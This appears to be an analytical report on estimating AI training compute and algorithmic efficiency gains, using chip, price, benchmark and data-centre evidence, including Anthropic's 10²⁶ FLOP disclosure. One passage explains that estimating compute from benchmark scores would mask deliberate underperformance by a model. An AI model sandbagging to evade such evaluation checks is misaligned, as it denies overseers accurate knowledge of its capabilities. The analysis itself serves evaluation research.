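Distillation and synthetic data also weaken the link between compute and capability, since the reported total may omit the compute used to train the larger model that generated the data. Developers have also become better at choosing and filtering ordinary training text. As a result, a newer model can outperform an older one trained with more compute, as is probably the case with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

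### Effective compute

Researchers combine the amount of compute and the quality of methods in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become 30 times as efficient since 2023, a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms, the amount a developer using 2023 methods would have needed to match it. The efficiency gain includes improvements in data, although many researchers call the whole gain "algorithmic progress".

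Nobody can observe efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the usual estimates of it to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate.

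Most later work starts from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which most authors round to three. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their loss on standard collections of text, and added a yearly improvement to the scaling law. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year. But the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reasoning training that has mattered most since.

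Other approaches have also given estimates of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score with open-weight models has fallen. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3 times a year, efficiency was rising about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists these two results alongside a guess of four times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model and another concerns the price of running it.

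Using their capability scale instead of loss, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved sixfold a year. They used the slope from the Llama models to calculate how much capability extra compute should have added, and attributed the rest of the improvement to efficiency. The estimate depends heavily on that slope. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

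The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest recent estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several levels of capability and, for each, draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the typical line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of all the lines.

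This rate describes catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's answers. The lines also rest on few models, so one inefficient leader can distort them. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute, though methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 appeared a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with an estimated fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 244 million times.

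Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these studies in February 2026 and gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

### Experiments on where efficiency comes from

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training models themselves, because they then know the compute exactly. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) to separate the effects of better data from those of better model design. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

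In one experiment, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. This rate is lower than nearly all the estimates from public models, partly because the experiment left out post-training and could use only published methods.

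Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Many design advances made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. Data quality may also matter less in a large model, which can learn from almost any useful data. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is a million times larger than their largest run, so the ratio of 12 to 3.7 may not hold at the frontier.

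Gundlach and colleagues found direct evidence that efficiency depends on scale. They removed or replaced individual improvements in small models and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects. Earlier estimates put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

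Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the amount of compute. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about an eighth as much compute as the older LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains they could identify totaled 3,360-fold. Two changes accounted for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and the discovery that developers should increase training text as fast as model size.

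That extrapolation is very long, since the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, some of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of applying a few old ideas with more compute. Efficiency would then depend on scale. A developer's methods could be 30 times more efficient than the old ones at one scale and 300 times more efficient at another, and the measured rate of progress would depend on which older model researchers chose for comparison.

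| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | Controlled experiment | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a yearly improvement | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, leading models | Capability scale and Llama slopes | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Judgement after a review | 10× (range 2–50×) |
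| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | Lines through the models using least compute | 16–60× |

### How missing figures bias the estimates

Estimating how capability varies with training compute across public models requires a compute figure for each model. Researchers often have none for the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, so they leave those models out. Denain (2025) notes that the trends in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* exclude many of the top performers, including o1.

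Missing compute data for closed models can make estimates of efficiency gains too high or too low. Suppose public data show one model reaching a certain level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP and another reaching it a year later with 5 × 10²⁴. Efficiency appears to have risen 20-fold. If a closed model had already reached that level at the start of the year with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true gain was only fourfold. If instead a closed model reached it at the end of the year with 10²⁴ FLOP, the true gain was 100-fold. The first case may have happened with o1, which reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did and plausibly took less compute.

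When developers don't disclose a model's training compute, researchers can use outside estimates instead of leaving the model out. Mertens and colleagues did this for large closed models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute was still the main source of improvement when they repeated the analysis without the estimated figures. Their original analysis left out reasoning models. When they added ten of these, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

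Whitfill identifies a bias in the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that would remain even if every developer published its compute. The study treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient, but developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the study attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and understates progress in methods. If they instead use their better methods to train with less compute, it overstates that progress.

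In Whitfill's simulation, a true improvement of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of these patterns held. He also compared β in the 2024 study, about 0.04, with the value of 0.37 from controlled experiments. Taken at face value, the difference means that the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and that the yearly gain was about 12% rather than a factor of 2.7. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and according to the study, the low value comes from the size of the models in its data. Published compute figures would still help, because researchers could compare successive models from one developer, which differ less in method.

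### Splitting a hundredfold gain

Suppose an evaluator tests two models from one developer and finds that the newer one's lead is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If the developer discloses that training compute grew tenfold, the evaluator can divide 100 by 10 to find that better methods contributed the other factor of ten. Compute and methods then each account for half the gain on a logarithmic scale.

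If the developer discloses nothing about the newer model, the best outside estimate is still tenfold growth, but it could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

| What the evaluator knows | Growth in compute | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 10× | 10× |
| Estimate, if the truth is 30 times lower | 0.33× | 300× |
| Estimate, if the truth is 30 times higher | 300× | 0.33× |

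The evaluator can probably dismiss the bottom row, since it would mean the developer's methods got worse. But compute could still have grown a hundredfold with no improvement in methods, or stayed the same while methods improved a hundredfold. If the older model's compute is equally uncertain, the error could reach a factor of 900.

Even with an exact compute figure, the split between compute and methods would be an estimate, because the hundredfold gain is an estimate. The evaluator has to convert test scores into effective compute, using a slope like the one from the Llama models. The same difference in scores corresponds to a 48-fold gain with the steepest of the three Llama slopes and about a 630-fold gain with the shallowest. Methods would then have contributed a factor of between 5 and 63. This range is wide, but it is much narrower than 0.33 to 300 and rules out both extremes.

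A one-sided limit on compute can also be useful. If the developer said only that the newer model took at most three times the compute of the older one, the original estimate would imply that methods contributed at least a 33-fold gain. McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would support the same reasoning if he had named the models it covers and given a figure for an earlier model.

### What the split means for forecasts

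According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also rises threefold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. If chip or power shortages then held training compute constant, progress would continue at about 40% of its former speed. It would continue at about 60% if efficiency rose tenfold a year, and at 7% with Whitfill's pessimistic figure of 12% a year.

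These figures rest on the assumption that methods would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. If the best methods help mainly at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a halt in compute growth would slow efficiency gains too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising. The slowdown is uncertain, the paper adds, because researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs in the expectation that compute would keep growing, and might find different ones if it stopped. Whether efficiency gains would slow matters especially for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, since the systems might have to do so without much more compute.

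How fast the compute needed for a new capability falls determines how long only a few developers can afford it. Suppose the first model able to help with a serious cyberattack takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer with only 10²⁴ FLOP could match that model after a little over four years. It would take 20 months at MIRI's 16-fold rate and about 13 months at its 60-fold rate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several developers followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. But it argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute in most cases, because the leader keeps improving its models during the months a follower needs to train a new one.

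## Estimating the compute of models whose developers withhold it

Most comparisons between leading models use compute figures estimated by outsiders. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its notes include a developer-reported total for only one of them, Inflection-2. Epoch AI graded nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, only a judgement that the model probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also named 22 other models that it thought were below that level but could not confidently rule out. The quality of an estimate depends mostly on what the developer has disclosed.

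### Parameters and training text

The most reliable estimates use the operation count, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers. For Llama 3.1-405B, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI used this method for seven of the 33 models and graded six of those estimates high-precision. If both inputs are right, the remaining error is fairly small; for DeepSeek-V3, different ways of counting attention changed the total by about a quarter.

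The error is much larger when the developer withholds the number of tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but cannot tell from the files how much text it was trained on. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter. An outsider who knew only a model's size and guessed the wrong end of that range would get its training compute wrong by a factor of 20.

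### Chips and training time

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but they sometimes publicise details of their hardware. An outsider who knows how many chips a training run used, and for how long, can estimate its compute by multiplying chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and grades this estimate high-precision because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, disclosed enough about the chips and schedule. The grade assumes that their statements were accurate.

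OpenAI said less about GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI assumed ranges for the number of H100 chips and the length of the run. The table combines these ranges with the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and Epoch AI's usual utilisation range of 30–50%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 127.5 | 165 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
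| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

The highest total is nearly eight times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 2.5. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their highest or all at their lowest, and if they vary independently, about nine in ten combinations fall between 1.4 and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The accuracy of this narrower range depends on the assumptions about chips and days. The total could also be up to twice as high if OpenAI did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes faster.

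When a developer doesn't disclose how many chips it used, outsiders can estimate training compute from what it says about cost. Willison (2025) recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At $2 an hour, $30 million pays for 15 million H100 hours, which comes to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Anthropic's comments, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The range is wide because "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, and chip prices and utilisation also vary.

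### Price and speed

If a developer discloses nothing about training, outsiders can still infer something about the model's size from its price and response speed. Reading a prompt takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a larger model costs more to run.

Suppose a developer charges $5 for a million input tokens and keeps 90% of that as its margin over computing costs. The remaining 50 cents pays for 15 minutes on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, or 4.5 × 10¹¹ per token. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, the model has about 220 billion active parameters. To estimate training compute, an outsider also has to guess how much text the developer used. At 100 tokens per parameter, this model would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

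The compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed profit margin. If the developer keeps 80% of the price instead of 90%, it spends twice as much on computing, which doubles the estimated number of active parameters. At the same ratio of training text to parameters, the estimated amount of text also doubles, so the compute estimate rises fourfold, to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers also set prices according to competition and demand, so a price cut may reflect a smaller model, more efficient serving, or a lower margin.

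A model's output speed provides a separate upper limit on its size. The chips read the model's parameters from memory at each step of writing an answer. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so at 100 steps a second they can read at most 270 billion bytes per step, or 270 billion parameters stored in one byte each. Outsiders can see how fast the words arrive, but they do not know how many chips share the work. Some systems also produce several tokens per step, which could let a model several times larger write at the same visible speed.

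Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, combined this kind of reasoning with a guess that Anthropic had about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power to train its Opus 4 models. He estimated that they had 650 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He then checked whether a model of that size would give Anthropic plausible profit margins at its published prices. Nobody has measured the typical error of such estimates, because the developers have not published the true figures.

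### Benchmark scores

As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects scores for that model and for other models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute and reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

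Because methods improve, including older models would lead to overestimates of a newer model's compute. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
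| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

Counting a further test that left out the whole Llama 3 family, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is surprisingly good, but the testing covered only a handful of models, none trained with more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method may be less accurate for larger models from developers who keep their methods secret, which are the models for which outsiders need estimates.

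GPT-4.5 is such a case. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from its benchmark scores. This is below the lowest hardware-based estimate and about a fifth of the middle one. GPT-4.5 may have gained less from its compute than the models used to fit the curves did, in which case an estimate based on its scores would be too low.

Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because part of their scores comes from the extra compute they use at inference. A rough calculation suggests that applying it to such models could greatly overestimate their training compute. Tenfold more training compute adds about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 34 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If training compute explained the whole gap, Fable 5.1 would have needed 2,500 times the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch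 AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 90 times Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at the high end of what outsiders have proposed for a Claude model.

Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output. Meta reported using slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for its video model Movie Gen. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better videos, and both companies had more computing power than Meta had used. Epoch AI therefore judged that both models had probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but it did not estimate a figure for either.

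### Why estimates from scores are circular

An estimate from benchmark scores is the amount of compute a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed to reach those scores. Anyone who then uses the estimate to judge the model's capability will find that the model scores about as well as its compute predicts, because the estimate assumes that it does.

The circularity would defeat the check for deliberate underperformance, in which an evaluator looks for scores well below what a model's compute predicts. If a model deliberately underperformed on every benchmark, the method would underestimate its training compute, and its low scores would then look normal. The circularity would also hide differences in efficiency. A developer whose methods were three times as efficient as its rivals' would appear to have used equally efficient methods and three times as much compute as it did.

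Whether GPT-4.5 looks efficient therefore depends on which compute estimate an analyst uses. The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP assumes ordinary efficiency. If the middle hardware estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is right, the model used about five times that much compute to get the same scores. If the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues took from an outside estimate is right, it used more than 60 times as much. Only the last two estimates are evidence about efficiency, and they differ by a factor of 13.

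Estimates from scores can still help a researcher guess how many chips a developer needed, or whether a model is likely to be above a legal threshold. But a database that also includes estimates from hardware should clearly mark the ones from scores, as Epoch AI does in its notes, so that researchers studying the link between compute and capability can leave them out.

### GPT-5

The training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is hard to estimate by any of these methods. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training text or hardware, and its reasoning training makes benchmark scores a poor guide to compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) nevertheless concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation.

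Before new reasoning methods appeared around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made extra reinforcement learning far more useful, so that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Epoch AI warned that the tenfold reduction was a rough estimate based on limited data and varied between benchmarks.

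This explains how OpenAI could have outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare computing power to do either. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and many suitable tasks, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI had pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

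If GPT-5's pretraining took as much compute as GPT-4o's training, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reinforcement learning added a third, the total would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total would fit Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, although Epoch AI called the exact numbers uncertain. It would be about half the lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 and a sixth of the middle one.

The weak point in Epoch AI's argument is the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If OpenAI began at 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 and kept up that pace for the 11 months until GPT-5, reinforcement learning would have grown to more than five times pretraining. GPT-5's total would then be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well inside the range for GPT-4.5. The pretraining figure used here, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is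 also an estimate from benchmark scores and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's conclusion is plausible because shortages of tasks and time probably slowed OpenAI down, but it depends more on a judgement about the company's circumstances than on measurement of GPT-5.

The estimated fall in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 also concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A reader who saw only the fall in final-run compute might wrongly conclude that OpenAI needed fewer chips.

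Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. It reasoned that once post-training used a large share of the total, developers could no longer expand it without adding substantially to that total, and that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 without publishing its training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction was right.

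### How many models have an estimate

Our World in Data's chart of training compute covers notable AI models since 1950 and relies on Epoch AI's database. As of December 2026, about half the models are missing from the chart, according to Ritchie, because researchers could not produce even a rough estimate. These are mainly frontier models, including nearly all of the leading models of the past year.

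Developers of closed models stopped publishing parameter and token counts, which ruled out the best method of estimating training compute. Reasoning training then made benchmark scores unusable as a substitute for the newest models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list therefore has estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 but none for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the curves relating benchmark scores to compute were based on older, less efficient models and would have made the estimate too high.

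The estimates vary greatly in quality. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler take their warning about errors of a factor of 30 or more from Epoch AI's explanation of its confidence grades. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, those grades have described 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated margin even if the intervals are perfectly calibrated. A 30-fold error is far larger than the usual error for a model with published parameter and token counts, or than the average 2.2-fold error in the test of benchmark scores. Someone using the database should therefore check how Epoch AI estimated a particular figure before applying the factor of 30 to it.

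An analyst can allow for a wide margin of error in an estimate, but a chart that omits most of the recent leading models may show the wrong trend. If the missing models used less training compute than the largest known runs, as GPT-5 probably did, the chart will overstate how fast compute at the frontier is growing.

### Anthropic's upper limit for Claude

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's figure. IT之家 reported that he also said some of the models below this limit had advanced the frontier, and that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by disclosing this, but thought the subject too important to keep secret.

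Without McCandlish's mention of frontier models, "most" could refer mainly to small ones. Anthropic's 2026 releases included Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are smaller and cheaper than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. McCandlish's addition means that at least a few leading models were below the limit, but he did not name them.

He also explained little about how Anthropic counts compute. According to the clarification that backslashN cites, the limit includes post-training, whose omission would have been the most obvious way for the number to mislead. It is less clear whether he counts the compute of an earlier model when a new one is built on it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the limit as applying to a single training run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting again,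 and guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained version of Fable 5. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a first version and 4 × 10²⁵ to continue it, each run would be under 10²⁶, but the second version would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

Other work may fall outside the limit too. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, writing on the same day, expected that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a low figure for each run does not mean that a company with few chips could have done the same work.

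McCandlish's statement called into question several estimates, including Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models. Nesov concluded that at least some Opus models must be below 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make his estimate at least three times too high for them, and he revised his assumptions in a comment under backslashN's post.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
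| Number format used in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Halving the number of chips halves the estimate, and so does switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed. A smaller model should also be cheaper to run, so Anthropic's margins would have come out too high at its published prices. Nesov offset this by assuming that Anthropic's chips ran at about 40% of their potential when serving customers, instead of 60–70%. Both sets of assumptions fit the prices, so he could not have used the prices to choose between them, even though one implies four times as much training compute as the other.

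Epoch AI's earlier estimates look better, although the comparison is indirect because those estimates concern models released in 2025. Epoch put Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for Opus. In September 2025 it also pointed out that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year over the same period, but those runs did not always produce the best models.

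Anyone who assumed that leading Claude models would keep pace with the largest training runs would have overestimated their compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025. Growth of 4.6-fold a year, the historical rate Epoch AI used in its projections, would have brought its successors to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the middle of 2026, three times McCandlish's limit. Anthropic had encouraged this expectation by saying, in the statement Willison recorded, that future models would be "much bigger".

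McCandlish gave only an upper limit, so his statement can show that an estimate is too high but not that one is too low. It also does not test estimates for the largest models. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could all have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting it. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for Fable 5, and he reasons about its size from the same kinds of assumptions he had just had to revise for the Opus 4 models.

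## What chips, data centres and spending reveal

Nesov's estimates for the Opus 4 models started from a guess that Anthropic had 50,000 H100s for training them, and later from a guess of 25,000. Outsiders can estimate a company's total stock of chips more easily than the compute behind one model, because the chips need large buildings, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars. Satellites photograph the buildings, local authorities publish permits, and companies report sales and spending to investors.

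Developers use several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's total at about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Nesov's first guess is about a quarter of that and his second about an eighth. One training run could plausibly use either share, so the total is not enough to tell which guess is better.

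### From satellite images to chips

Cooling equipment gives the best view of a data centre's size from above, because almost all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from its type, dimensions and fans. The next step is a short formula:

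IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling for the building, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

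Permits and utility records provide separate evidence of a site's power demand and supply. Operators usually need an air-pollution permit that lists their backup diesel generators, and the generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. This is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity may be much smaller than peak demand. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 showing that xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis received 150 megawatts from the grid and had requested another 150.

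Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It tested its cooling model partly on cases it had also used to tune it, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the size of the building, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

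Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. This requires knowing the type of chip, which Epoch often infers from what the owner was buying at the time. A wrong guess about the chip can change the estimate of computing capacity more than an error in the power figure does. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded a new mix of chips for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The site's estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

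Epoch's directory now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. That is about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Adding up the known sites a developer uses will therefore usually underestimate its total capacity.

### Estimating each developer's total

Chip makers' sales figures cover the whole world but give little information about who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own millions and use many of them for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

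Epoch's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement of electrical capacity |
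| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo and Amazon's data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company filings and satellite images |

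Of the four largest figures, OpenAI's has the firmest basis. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and Epoch AI converted this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales. Epoch's second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

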